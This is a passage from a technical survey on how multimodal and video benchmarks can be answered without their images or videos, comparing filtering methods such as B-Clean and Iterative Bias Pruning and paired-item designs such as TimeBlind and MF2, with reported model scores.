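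| Qwen2.5-VL-72B on EgoToM | Belief | Next actions |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| Visual corrections | 45.3% | 40.3% |
| Reasoning corrections | 50.9% | 49.2% |
| Both | 59.8% | 57.3% |

The visual corrections alone helped little, which suggests that the model's main weakness was inference. But both sets of corrections together raised the belief score by 16.2 points, more than the nine-point sum of their separate gains, so better attention to the picture may help more once the reasoning improves.

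The reasoning corrections came from the right and wrong answers to 30% of EgoToM's own questions, so they may also capture how the correct options are worded, as a text-only probe would. This could explain some of the gain. Testing the corrected model without the video would show how much of the gain depends on the video.

### Short films and a video game

*MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,335 four-option questions about what the characters in 168 short films know, feel or intend. Annotators watched each film before writing questions about it. The films come from SF20K, the collection that Ghermi and colleagues used because models have memorized little about its films.

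Villa-Cueva and colleagues' results for LLaVA-Video-7B make it possible to separate what the wording, the dialogue and the picture each added:

| Input | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 25.0% | |
| Question and options | 40.1% | 15.1 |
| Transcript added | 45.6% | 5.5 |
| Frames added | 52.0% | 6.4 |

More than half of the model's margin over chance on MoMentS came from the question and options. Social-IQ 2.0, the successor to Social-IQ, was worse in this respect, since the same model scored 56.2% from the questions and options alone, more than it scored on MoMentS with the full input.

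The strongest model tested, LLaVA-Video-72B, scored 62.1% with the transcript of the relevant scene and 67.7% when it also had video frames. People who had the picture and sound averaged 86.3% on a sample of 100 questions. Across models, frames added 7.9 points on questions annotators had marked as depending on body language and 3.6 points on those marked as depending on speech.

Villa-Cueva and colleagues conclude that models make too little use of the picture. That may be true, but the people they compared the models with could always see the picture. Without a score for people given only the transcript, we can't tell how many of the questions require more than the dialogue.

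*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game in which the player's choices change the story. It has 532 questions with six options each. The answers come from the game's own records, such as its script and a chart of every possible storyline, which are a firmer basis than a guess about what a stranger believed.

Removing the sound lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by about six points, or roughly 32 questions. If a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be about two points, so the overall drop is unlikely to be chance. The largest losses were on questions about emotions and about what caused an outcome. Huang and colleagues give the example of a character who says something hostile while their posture is friendly. A model without the sound can misread that character.

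This experiment kept the picture, so it doesn't show how many questions require it. The clips also keep some of the game's on-screen notices, including reports of changes in how characters feel about each other. A model without sound could read such a notice instead of inferring the change from the characters' behavior.

### Whether a written test measures the same ability

Jin and colleagues describe theory of mind as building a model of another person's mind from words, vision or both. On this view, the inference doesn't depend on whether the evidence comes from words or vision, so a written test is a valid way to measure it. A model also can't fail a written test through poor vision, which made GPT-4's trouble with false beliefs clear.

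The opposing view is that picking out the relevant cues is part of understanding people. Li and colleagues call selecting important frames "a part of the inference problem". Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoMi-ToM* that written scenarios are far removed from real interactions.

People decide where to look partly by thinking about other minds, which is a good reason to take this view seriously. A viewer who suspects that Sam knows about the keys will watch his face when Nadia asks her question. The story's writer has already made that judgment, so the reader benefits from the writer's theory of mind.

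Some evidence suggests that models can improve at this part of the task. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that training a video model to find the relevant frames significantly improved its results on Social-IQ 2.0. The improvement is hard to interpret because models can answer many of that benchmark's questions from the answer options alone.

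*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) tested a prompt that leads models step by step from what they see to its social meaning. Compared with an ordinary prompt, it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on MoMentS by 5.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 6.5. The models evidently made better use of the videos with this prompt, but they may have noticed more, reasoned better or both.

A high score on written stories is good evidence that a model can infer mental states from stated facts, but much weaker evidence that it would understand the same people on film, because the test never required it to find those facts itself.

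### Telling a failure to perceive from a failure to infer

An evaluator could find out where a model goes wrong by giving it the same scene in three forms: the video, a written record and a short story. The record would list everything visible and audible in order, without interpretation. For example, it would include that Sam's head turns toward the drawer for a second, that the phone rings, and that Sam waits two seconds before he answers, but not that he saw his father or hesitated.

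| Video | Complete record | Short story | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Perceiving the scene |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Picking out the relevant facts |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Inferring the mental state |

The evaluator would need many questions and a blind test, since a model can guess some answers. People should also answer from the record. If they do worse with the record than with the video, the record is missing something important. A model might also fail with the record because it handles long texts badly. The evaluator could check this by asking for simple facts, such as where Sam was looking when the drawer closed.

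EgoToM comes close to this experiment, but its narration is so incomplete that GPT-4-Turbo's score of 47% on beliefs from narration could be due to either poor inference or missing details. MMToM-QA would suit the experiment better because its simulator already has a record of every object and action. A similar experiment on SAVU-Bench, the test of locating things by sight and sound, suggested that perception was the main difficulty.

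*Mind the Motions* (2025) separates perception from inference in another way, using four-second clips of body language. In one task, a model has to identify the gesture or expression in the clip. In another, the model is told what the gesture or expression is and has to choose the most likely mental state behind it. Comparing a model's results on the two tasks shows whether it has trouble perceiving the cue or inferring the mental state from it.

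## Deleting questions that can be answered without the input

The simplest way to repair a benchmark is to delete the questions that models can answer without the input. The result depends on which models are used for filtering, how many of them must answer a question correctly before it is deleted, and whether the same models are later evaluated on the benchmark.

### Two filters from 2024

The basic procedure has four steps:

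1. Run several models on every item without the image.
2. Count how many of the models get each item right.
3. Delete the items on which that number reaches a set limit.
4. Have people review the rest.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes how MMStar's designers filtered 22,401 items from six image benchmarks. They ran eight text-only models, including GPT-4 Turbo, on the items and deleted every one that at least three models got right, which left 11,607. Three experts then picked 1,500 items whose answers depend on the image, with 250 for each of six abilities. The paper gives "What is the capital of Nebraska?" as an example of a question that doesn't need its image.

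None of 22 text-only models scored above 26.4% on the finished benchmark, where chance is 24.6%. The designers take this as proof that the items need their images. But eight of the 22 models had been used to filter the items, so they were bound to do badly. Refusals probably also pushed several scores well below chance. The other 14 models are a fairer check, and the best of them were also close to chance. But they were all smaller than the largest filtering models, so their scores are weak evidence of what a stronger model could do.

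*MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test of whether a model can answer a question. It ran four text-only models ten times on each question from MMMU, the benchmark of college subjects. A model passed a question if it was right more than five times, and the paper deleted questions that at least three models passed. One MMMU question asks for the stages of a virus infection labeled in a figure. Llama 3 70B wrote that it had no image, then correctly chose the option that listed the stages in their standard order.

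Yue and colleagues sampled 1,800 of the remaining items, 60 from each of 30 subjects. Text-only models could still answer some of them from hints in the options, so experts, with help from language models, raised the number of options from four to ten. They also dropped 70 items that had no clear connection to their image, leaving 1,730.

The extra options lowered GPT-4o's score with images from 64.7% to 54.0%. Some of that drop occurs because random guesses are right less often when there are more options. If GPT-4o answered 53% of the questions correctly without guessing and guessed the rest at random, it would score 64.7% with four options and 57.7% with ten. The remaining 3.7-point drop suggests that some of the new wrong options were plausible.

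### Why filters expire

MMMU-Pro's filter left in many questions that newer models can answer without the images. Asadi and colleagues tested models in mirage-mode, where the prompt refers to an image that isn't provided. Of the 1,730 questions, GPT-5.1 answered 829 correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 858 and Gemini 3 Pro answered 772. These tests used the four-option version, so the results apply to the filter and not to the extra answer options.

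Some of the 829 correct answers were lucky guesses. If GPT-5.1 worked out some answers from the text and guessed the rest at random, it worked out about 529 and guessed the other 300 correctly. On that estimate, nearly a third of the benchmark could be answered without the images, even after filtering to remove such questions.

A filter removes only the questions that its own models can answer, and GPT-5.1 is much stronger than the four models that Yue and colleagues used. Their rule also kept any question that only two of the four models could answer. MMMU-Pro has been public since 2024, so its questions may also have entered the training data of later models. Asadi and colleagues argue that, for this reason, any newly curated public benchmark will be out of date by the next generation of models.

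### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose repeating the filtering for each comparison, using the models being compared. Their method, B-Clean, runs every model in mirage-mode and deletes each question that at least one of them answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. An optional step, which Asadi and colleagues did not use in their experiment, trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and removes any others it can answer.

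They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks and three models:

| Benchmark | Items | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

About a quarter of the questions in each benchmark remained, and the rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues consider this consistent with the original rankings being partly inflated by answers that didn't come from the images.

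The ranking changes are weak evidence for that. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, and both changes were swaps between second and third place. After cleaning, the models that swapped were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten apart on MedXpertQA-MM, and gaps that small could easily be chance. A more solid result is that GPT-5.1 lost its eight-point lead (about 138 questions) over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro.

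### How many items B-Clean deletes by luck

If three models guess independently on a five-option item, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (4/5)³ = 48.8%

B-Clean would therefore delete almost half of a five-option benchmark even if every item needed its image. It actually deleted 74.3% of MedXpertQA-MM. Suppose that at least one model can work out a share k of the items from the text, and that all three guess independently on the others:

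k + (1 − k) × 48.8% = 74.3%, so k ≈ 50%

On these assumptions, B-Clean deleted about 1,000 of the 2,000 items for a good reason and another 490 by luck.

The real number of deletions caused by lucky guesses is probably lower, because similar models tend to make similar guesses. If the three models always guessed the same option, luck would account for only about 130 deletions. The blind scores do show some agreement. If the models' correct answers had been unrelated, at least one model would have been right on 82% of the items, which is higher than the actual share.

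The rules of the different filters vary greatly in how many good items they waste. For items that no model can answer from the text, this is the share each rule would delete if all the models guessed independently:

| Filter | An item goes if | Deleted by luck |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar, four options | at least three of eight models are right | 32% |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | at least three of four models are right more than five times in ten | under 0.01% |
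| B-Clean, four options | at least one of three models is right | 58% |
| B-Clean, five options | at least one of three models is right | 49% |

The MMMU-Pro figure assumes that a model guesses independently each time. If each model always repeated its first guess, the rule would delete about 5%.

Deletions caused by lucky guesses also limit how many models B-Clean can compare. With ten models guessing independently at random, only 11% of a five-option benchmark would remain. Repeating the blind test with the options in a new order would help. If B-Clean deleted an item only when a model answered it correctly in at least four of five runs, three models guessing at random would remove about 2% of the items.

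### Scores below chance

On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 got 37 of 240 questions right, while random guessing would get about 48. Guessing would do this badly only about one time in 20, so although bad luck is possible, the way the questions were selected is a more likely explanation.

If a model ignored images completely, it would give the same answers with and without them. B-Clean would delete every item the model got right, so the model would score zero on the rest. A model that uses some images but guesses from the text when it can't read one has a milder version of the same problem, because its guess from the text was wrong on every question that B-Clean kept.

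If GPT-5.1 could read 15.4% of the remaining images and always repeated its wrong guess on the others, it would score 15.4%. Another model with the same ability that had not taken part in the filtering might guess the others at random. It would score

15.4% + 84.6% × 20% = 32%

The second model would appear twice as good without being any better at reading images. Asadi and colleagues warn that scores after B-Clean are only relative, so they should not be treated as absolute measures or compared with scores of models that weren't part of the cleaning. Adding a fourth model therefore requires filtering the questions again and rescoring the first three.

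Scores also fall for reasons other than models losing credit for blind answers. Questions that are easy to answer from the text are often easy with the image too, and B-Clean removes them. Questions with a wrong answer key tend to survive, because a sensible guess doesn't match the key. So a cleaned benchmark can be harder partly because a larger share of its questions are faulty.

### Pruning in rounds

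Brown and colleagues delete questions according to how predictable they are from the other questions in the test. Their method, Iterative Bias Pruning, builds on the Test-set Stress-Test, in which a text-only probe trains on part of a benchmark and answers the rest. Each question gets a bias score, which is the probe's score on that question when it was held out of training. The method then works in rounds:

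1. Calculate a bias score for every remaining question.
2. Stop if no score is above a chosen threshold.
3. Delete a batch of the questions with the highest scores.
4. Repeat until the number of deletions reaches a chosen limit.

Designers have to retrain the probe after each batch of deletions because the deletions change the patterns in the remaining questions. Suppose the answer is "2" for 55 of 100 counting questions, "3" for 25, and something else for 20. If a designer deletes 40 of the "2" questions, "3" becomes the most common answer, correct for 25 of the remaining 60 (42%), and a probe can learn to guess that instead.

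Deleting predictable questions lowers the blind score almost automatically, so a lower blind score is not enough to show that pruning worked. Brown and colleagues therefore also compare the input gap after pruning with the gap after deleting the same number of questions at random. If random deletion widens the gap just as much, choosing questions by their bias scores had no benefit.

### VSI-Bench-Debiased

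For their released repair of VSI-Bench, the test of spatial understanding in videos, Brown and colleagues wrote filters by hand for each type of question instead of using this automatic method. The filters relied on statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. They cut the benchmark from 5,130 questions to 2,362.

The main test used LLaVA-Video-7B after extra training on questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its blind score fell from 44.7 on the full benchmark to 32.0 on the reduced one, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The input gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

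| Questions deleted from VSI-Bench | Share deleted | Input gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Chosen at random (average of ten runs) | 54% | 12.4 |
| Automatic pruning, same share of every question type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Automatic pruning, same number of each type as the hand-written filters | 54% | 14.5–14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |

This is better evidence than the scores after B-Clean, because the filters didn't use LLaVA-Video's own answers. The random deletions also show that making the test smaller doesn't widen the gap by itself. Cambrian-S, another video model, had a similar result, with its gap growing from 19.2 to 26.0 points after filtering, compared with 19.4 after random deletion.

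The gap hardly changed for models that already had low blind scores, such as LLaVA-Video-7B before the extra training. One would expect this if the deleted questions mainly helped models that had learned the patterns.

The deletions only partly repaired the benchmark. The extra training still raised LLaVA-Video's blind score by 11.7 points on the reduced version, compared with 18.8 on the original. Brown and colleagues did not rerun the Test-set Stress-Test on the reduced version, so they don't know how many patterns remain or whether the deletions created new ones.

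The filters also changed what the benchmark measures. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The easy questions went from 4% of the test to 9%, while the medium ones went from 7% to 2%. This new mix of questions can change a model's overall score by itself. It can't fully explain why the gap widened, since automatic pruning also widened the gap when it removed the same share of every question type. Brown and colleagues released the filtered set as a separate benchmark, not a replacement for VSI-Bench, because the mix had changed.

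They also pruned MMMU, where the probe had found few patterns to learn. Deleting 100 of 900 questions changed the gap of another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range produced by 1,000 random deletions. This fits the idea that pruning helps only where there are patterns to remove. But the same model's gap didn't grow on VSI-Bench-Debiased either, so it may be a poor model for detecting such changes.

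Which questions get deleted also depends on the model used as the probe. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with LLaMA-3-8B, only about 60% of the 1,000 most suspicious VSI-Bench questions remained on the list. They conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

### Screening 381,614 video questions

Song and colleagues filtered questions on a much larger scale to build Video-Index. They screened all 381,614 multiple-choice items from 112 of the 115 video benchmarks in their five-level audit. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B on each item with the options alone, with the question and options, and with a single frame. They also tested the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B with 32 frames, once in order and once shuffled. Together, these tests removed 76% of the distinct questions.

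That 76% is not the share of questions with a shortcut, because this part of the screening removes easy questions as well as flawed ones. A small model that answers correctly from 32 frames in order has used the video as intended. Lucky guesses can also remove questions. The smaller model is run twice, and if it guessed independently each time, it would be right at least once on 44% of four-option questions.

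Song and colleagues then ranked the surviving questions by how close any of the five attempts had come to the correct answer, and set out to keep the 840 that had resisted best. Before using them, they had Claude Opus 5 compare the marked answers with the video frames. It rejected 372 of the 840:

| Reason for rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| The frames contradicted the marked answer | 205 |
| The frames of a short video couldn't confirm the answer | 127 |
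| The answer depended on a special definition or a subjective judgment | 40 |

Almost a quarter of the most resistant questions therefore seem to have had wrong answers in the key. Song and colleagues point out that selecting questions that every attempt got wrong also raises the share with doubtful answers. A designer who filters this way without checking the answers may end up with a benchmark that no model can do well on because its answer key is wrong.

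They replaced the rejected questions with others that passed. The final 840 questions come from 76 benchmarks and are divided equally among perception, time, space and physics, and reasoning and knowledge. For 219 questions about longer videos, Claude could neither verify the answer nor find evidence against it.

### Scores on Video-Index

Random guessing would score 29.7% on average. These are some of the results:

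| | With video | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.5% | 1.4% |
| Molmo2-8B | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 56.8% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6% | 24.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3% | 18.7% |
| People | 55.0% | 17.5% |

(The tools let a model choose, crop and enlarge frames.)

The strongest models did much better with the video than without it, so using the video clearly helps on the final set. But without the video, all the models and the people scored below chance. The screening kept questions whose most plausible answer is wrong, and people and models tend to find the same answers plausible.

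For example, in one question, a video of a butterfly emerging from its chrysalis plays in reverse, and the model must identify the transformation. The correct option is that the butterfly turns back into an insect in the cocoon. All nine small open models and Claude Opus 5 with fixed frames picked the normal direction, while three models with tools answered correctly. Reversed clips appear in 88 of the 840 questions.

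Qwen3-VL-8B's score is low by construction, because it did much of the filtering. Song and colleagues leave it out when they compare model rankings. The other small models may also be at a disadvantage, since they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A comparison set of about 830 questions, chosen from the same benchmarks without filtering, gives an idea of the effect:

| | Unfiltered set, with video | Video-Index, with video |
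|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, fixed frames | 66.7% | 56.8% |
| Molmo2-8B | 58.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude's lead | 7.9 points | 37.8 points |

Shortcuts probably make Claude's advantage look smaller than it is on the unfiltered questions. But filtering with small models also selects questions that small models get wrong, which exaggerates the advantage on the filtered questions. Neither column therefore gives the true difference in video understanding. Claude may also have benefited from being the model that checked the answers, although it was shown the marked answer when it did so.

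Song and colleagues also expect their filter to become outdated. They built a system that can assemble new benchmarks from the screened questions, repeat the attacks on each selection and replace any questions that fail. This makes it easier to filter again when stronger models appear, but the number of surviving questions will keep shrinking.

### What deletion costs

Deleting questions can remove whole subjects from a benchmark. Only 69 of MMStar's 1,500 items come from ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions, according to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024). At least six of the eight filtering models had answered 57.2% of ScienceQA's questions without the images. The experts' choices also affected the final mix, but a subject whose questions can often be answered from general knowledge will always lose more of them to the filter.

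Filtering also makes the remaining questions less typical. Suppose a medical benchmark includes many heavy smokers with a cough, most of whom have lung cancer. A model can guess "cancer" from the patient's history, so the filter deletes those cases and keeps the smokers who have something else. The history is now misleading in nearly every remaining case. The filtered benchmark is good for testing whether a model uses the scan, but it would underestimate the model's accuracy on ordinary patients, whose histories are usually informative.

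A smaller test is also less precise. Keeping a quarter of the questions roughly doubles the standard error of a score, so a difference between two models has to be about twice as large to be distinguishable from noise.

Scores from before and after filtering can't be compared, because filtering may lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by keeping the full benchmark and only labeling the questions that models answered correctly without the input. The evaluator can then use the same saved answers to compute one score on all the questions, for comparison with earlier results, and another on the questions that seem to need the input.

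## Writing questions that require perception

Filtering only selects from existing questions, but designers can also write new ones that are hard to answer without the input. Each method blocks some shortcuts but not others, and each takes more labor, narrows the range of subjects or makes scoring less reliable.

### Writers who watch the material

For SF20K-Test, Ghermi and colleagues used amateur films, which have little written about them online. They had question writers watch the films, so the questions weren't limited to what a synopsis mentions.

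Many of the answers were still in the dialogue. A model given only the questions scored 14.7%. GPT-5 scored 28.6% with frames alone, 37.7% with subtitles alone and 56.2% with both. People who watch a film with the sound on don't keep track of whether they learned something from the picture or the sound, so the writers of a benchmark meant to test vision should also check each question against the subtitles.

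The main drawback of little-known works is the time it takes to watch them. They also limit what a benchmark can cover, since amateur films average about 13 minutes and can't test whether a model follows a two-hour plot. To find unfamiliar material for EvaOmni, their test of sound and picture together, Hu and colleagues used only videos uploaded after January 2025. They also dropped any that Gemini 3.1 Pro could describe in full from three frames. The date cutoff becomes less effective as newer models train on newer videos.

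### One question with two answers

The second version of the VQA benchmark, released in 2017, pairs similar pictures that have different answers to the same question. Annotators started with a question about one picture and looked for a second picture to pair with it. For example, "Is the kettle on the stove?" might come with two photographs of the same kitchen, one with the kettle on the stove and one with it on the table.

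A model that ignores the pictures receives identical text both times. If it always gives the same answer to the same text, it is right about one picture and wrong about the other:

accuracy on single items = 1 ÷ 2 = 50%

accuracy on pairs, if both answers must be right = 0 ÷ 1 = 0%

A model may also vary its answers at random. If it says "yes" with probability p each time, then:

chance that both answers are right = p × (1 − p)

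Suppose a benchmark asks the same yes/no question about two pictures, and the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. A blind model, which can't see the pictures, has a p(1 − p) chance of getting both right if it independently says "yes" with probability p each time. This chance is at most 25%, when p is one half, and falls to 9% for a model that says "yes" 90% of the time. VQA's standard score counts each picture separately, so a blind model can still earn up to half the points on such pairs. If both answers must be right to score, a blind model that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero.

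The evaluator also has to ask about the two pictures in separate sessions, because a program that received both together could guess opposite answers and get both right half the time.

### Pairs of videos

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to test whether models understand how things change over time. The benchmark has 600 sets, each with two videos and two opposite questions. In one set, a girl walking in a park gradually speeds up in the first video and slows down in the second. The questions are whether she speeds up and whether she slows down. A model passes a set only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, so random guessing would pass one set in 16 on average.

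| | Single answers | One question, both videos | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| People | 99.3% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2% | 60.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 77.3% | 58.5% | 46.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 57.8% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5, shuffled frames | 49.6% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5, one frame | 52.2% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, no video | 47.3% | 9.4% | 1.5% |

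LLaVA-Video-7B scores above chance on single answers but below chance when it has to be right about both videos. This happens when a model tends to give the same answer whichever video it receives.

Without the video, GPT-5 scored 9.4% in the middle column instead of zero, probably because its answers varied between runs. A model that gave an answer other than its usual one about one time in ten would get this score.

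Shuffling the frames reduced GPT-5's score to about the level of guessing, so the questions depend on frame order. But the models' low scores with the frames in order are partly due to coarse sampling. The videos average 8.5 seconds, and the models received one frame per second. At five frames per second, the share of sets passed rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 46.3% to 51.0% for GPT-5.

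This method is laborious because the videos have to be found or made. People recorded 57.7% of them specially, a simulator produced 18.3%, and the rest came from the internet. Reviewing the sets took another 62 hours. The method suits short clips with one visible difference, but it would be very hard to find two feature films that differ only in a character's motive.

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) reduced this cost by taking videos from nine existing sources, including recordings of robots and psychologists' tests of intuitive physics. Its benchmark, MVP, has about 55,000 items. Each video has a near-identical partner with the same question and the opposite answer, and a model must answer both correctly to get credit. People scored 92.9% and the best open model scored 40.2%; chance is 25%. *How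 Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) used MVP's videos without any question text and tested only whether a program could distinguish physically plausible events from implausible ones.

Paired videos block shortcuts in the question, but a written description of each video may still be enough to answer it. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 76% on *Vinoground* (2024) from captions alone.

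### True and false claims about whole films

For whole films, designers can pair the claims instead of the videos. *Movie Facts and Fibs (MF2)* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) contains 868 pairs of claims about 53 films that average 88 minutes. The writers watched each film, wrote a true claim about a memorable event or motive, and then made a false version by changing as few words as possible. A pair in this style about the kitchen scene could be "Ines has the letter with her when she talks to Tomas" and "Ines has posted the letter when she talks to Tomas".

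Models judge the two claims in each pair separately and get credit only if they are right about both. A model that calls every claim true would be right about half the claims but would score zero on pairs. The format also has no list of options, so a model can't benefit from favoring a certain position or comparing options.

But a blind model doesn't have to score zero, as it would with paired videos, because the two claims have different wording. It may remember the film or simply find one claim more plausible. Zaranis and colleagues tried to limit memory by choosing films from 1920 to 1970 with few online reviews. They then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with different inputs:

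| Input | Pairs with both claims right |
|---|---|
| Film title and year | 43.7% |
| Wikipedia synopsis | 25.5% |
| Video | 37.2% |
| Subtitles | 56.7% |
| Video and subtitles | 60.6% |

(Chance is 25%. People who had watched the film once scored 84.1% from memory.)

The model did better with only the title and year than with the video. If it guessed at random on the rest, it must have recalled or inferred the answers to about a quarter of the pairs from the title and the claims. Testing it without the title would help show how many of these answers it recalled.

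The video score may also be low because the model received only 120 frames per film, about one every 44 seconds, and silent frames rarely show a character's name. Adding the video to the subtitles raised the score by only 3.9 points, so MF2 mostly tested this model's understanding of dialogue.

The synopsis result is odd, since a synopsis should help with claims about major events. The model may have rejected any claim that wasn't in the synopsis. It would then reject both claims in many pairs and get no credit for those pairs.

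Claim pairs also take a lot of work. For MF2, 26 writers watched whole films, and 104 pairs had to be dropped after other people watched the films and commented on the claims.

### Answers in the model's own words

Open-ended questions have no answer options, so a model can't rule out implausible ones or spot patterns in how the correct ones are worded. But these questions can still give away their answers, especially if they include two possible answers.

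The drawback is less reliable scoring. To check GPT-4.1-nano, the small language model that marks answers on SF20K-Test, Ghermi and colleagues showed people 128 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was more accurate. The model's choices matched people's on 76.6% of the pairs, compared with 51.6% for the word-overlap measure ROUGE and 33.3% for random choice. Ranking two similar answers can be harder than marking one right or wrong, so the 23.4% disagreement isn't the model's error rate on single answers. But small differences between the scores of tested models could still come from the scoring model.

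People who watched the films scored 91.7% on about half the questions. Ghermi and colleagues attribute the missing points to human mistakes, questions with subjective answers, and errors by the judge.

### Asking for the evidence

Another way to reduce the credit for guesses is to ask where in the video the evidence is. On EvaOmni, a model must choose an option and also give the start and end times of the sounds and pictures that support it. Annotators marked these intervals when they wrote the questions. Hu and colleagues compare the two sets of intervals in two ways:

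coverage score = s × (share of sound intervals found + share of picture intervals found) ÷ 2

bottleneck score = s × the lower of the sound overlap and the picture overlap

overlap = time in both the model's and the annotators' intervals ÷ time in either

Here, s is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An interval counts as found if the model's interval overlaps it at all.

Suppose a kettle whistles from 0:40 to 0:44 and Tomas takes it off the stove from 0:44 to 0:48. A model answers correctly and gives 0:40–0:48 for the sound and 0:46–0:50 for the picture. The sound overlap is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 and the picture overlap is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33, so the bottleneck score is 0.33. The coverage score is 1, and it would still be 1 if the model had named an entire five-minute video as its evidence, but the bottleneck score would then be 4 ÷ 300, or about 0.01.

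| | Accuracy | Coverage | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.8% | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4% | 70.8% | 35.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 56.8% | 48.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 25.2% | 4.0% | 0.4% |

Requiring a model to locate the evidence can remove credit for guesses. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, for example, answers at the chance level for four options and gets almost no credit once it also has to locate the evidence.

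A low bottleneck score doesn't prove that a model guessed. Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, but with an overlap below 0.5 in at least one channel. It may have used the right moment and reported the times badly. If the evidence lasts two seconds, a one-second error at one end lowers the overlap to 0.67 or less. Correct intervals don't prove that the evidence led to the answer either, because a model could guess from the text and then search for a matching scene.

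The human bottleneck score implies an average overlap of about 97% on the questions people answered correctly, even for the channel they located less well. This is surprisingly high, because the people who took the test had not written the questions, and people who mark events independently rarely agree so closely on where the events begin and end. The score may therefore be too high a standard for models.

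Marking evidence takes time, but it helps designers find bad questions. For each EvaOmni question, a second expert checked the evidence intervals and looked for shortcuts, and two more experts reviewed the question if it was disputed. About 18% of the questions failed this review. The wrong options also came from sounds and pictures in the same video, so a model couldn't reject an option just because nothing like it occurs in the video.

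### Pictures as answer options

Written options always put part of the video into words. Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Another Text Benchmark*, built three tests in which a model has to compare frames with frames:

- Frame retrieval has 1,108 questions about what happens before or after an action in a home video. The options are the correct frames, the same frames in reverse, shuffled frames from across the video, and frames of the action on the wrong side of the one in the question.
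- Future prediction has 300 questions about simulated towers of blocks. A model gets the first eight frames and must choose what happens next. The wrong options are the correct frames in reverse, the first eight frames in reverse, and a sequence with its middle frames shuffled.
- The memory test has 20 videos of actions such as kicking off a shoe. In half of them, the moment of contact or release is missing. The model gets a frame of that moment and must say whether it appeared in the video.

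The memory test comes from a psychology experiment in which people often claimed to have seen a moment that was missing from the footage if the rest of it implied that the moment had happened. A model can't do well on this test by reporting what probably happened, because it would tend to answer "yes" even when the correct answer is "no".

| | Frame retrieval | Future prediction | Memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
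| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| People | 44.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.5% | 28.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.8% | 31.7% | 60.0% |

The memory test uses only 60 edited clips per model, so the standard error is about 6.5 points and none of these models is clearly better than guessing. In a closer comparison, Gemini recognized 83% of the frames that had appeared, but also reported receiving 67% of those that hadn't. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the figures were 57% and 37%. Gemini answered "yes" more often but was no better at telling the two cases apart.

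When Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the frames in the retrieval options with written descriptions, Gemini's score rose from 30.0% to 73.9%. They take this as evidence that text options can inflate scores. But the wrong options changed too. In the text version, two of the three wrong options describe actions from other videos, so a model can reject them because those actions don't occur in the video it is shown. In the visual version, the corresponding options use frames from the same video, reversed or shuffled. Harder written options lowered Gemini's score only to 71.5%, but none of these comparisons changes the format while keeping the wrong answers the same. People's score of 44% also suggests that the visual version is hard for reasons unrelated to the models' visual ability.

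With the towers, the effect was reversed, and Gemini's score fell from 69.6% to 45.1% when captions written by GPT-5.4 replaced the frames in the options. Captions lose the small differences between the sequences, which is a good reason to use visual options in a test meant to resist captions.

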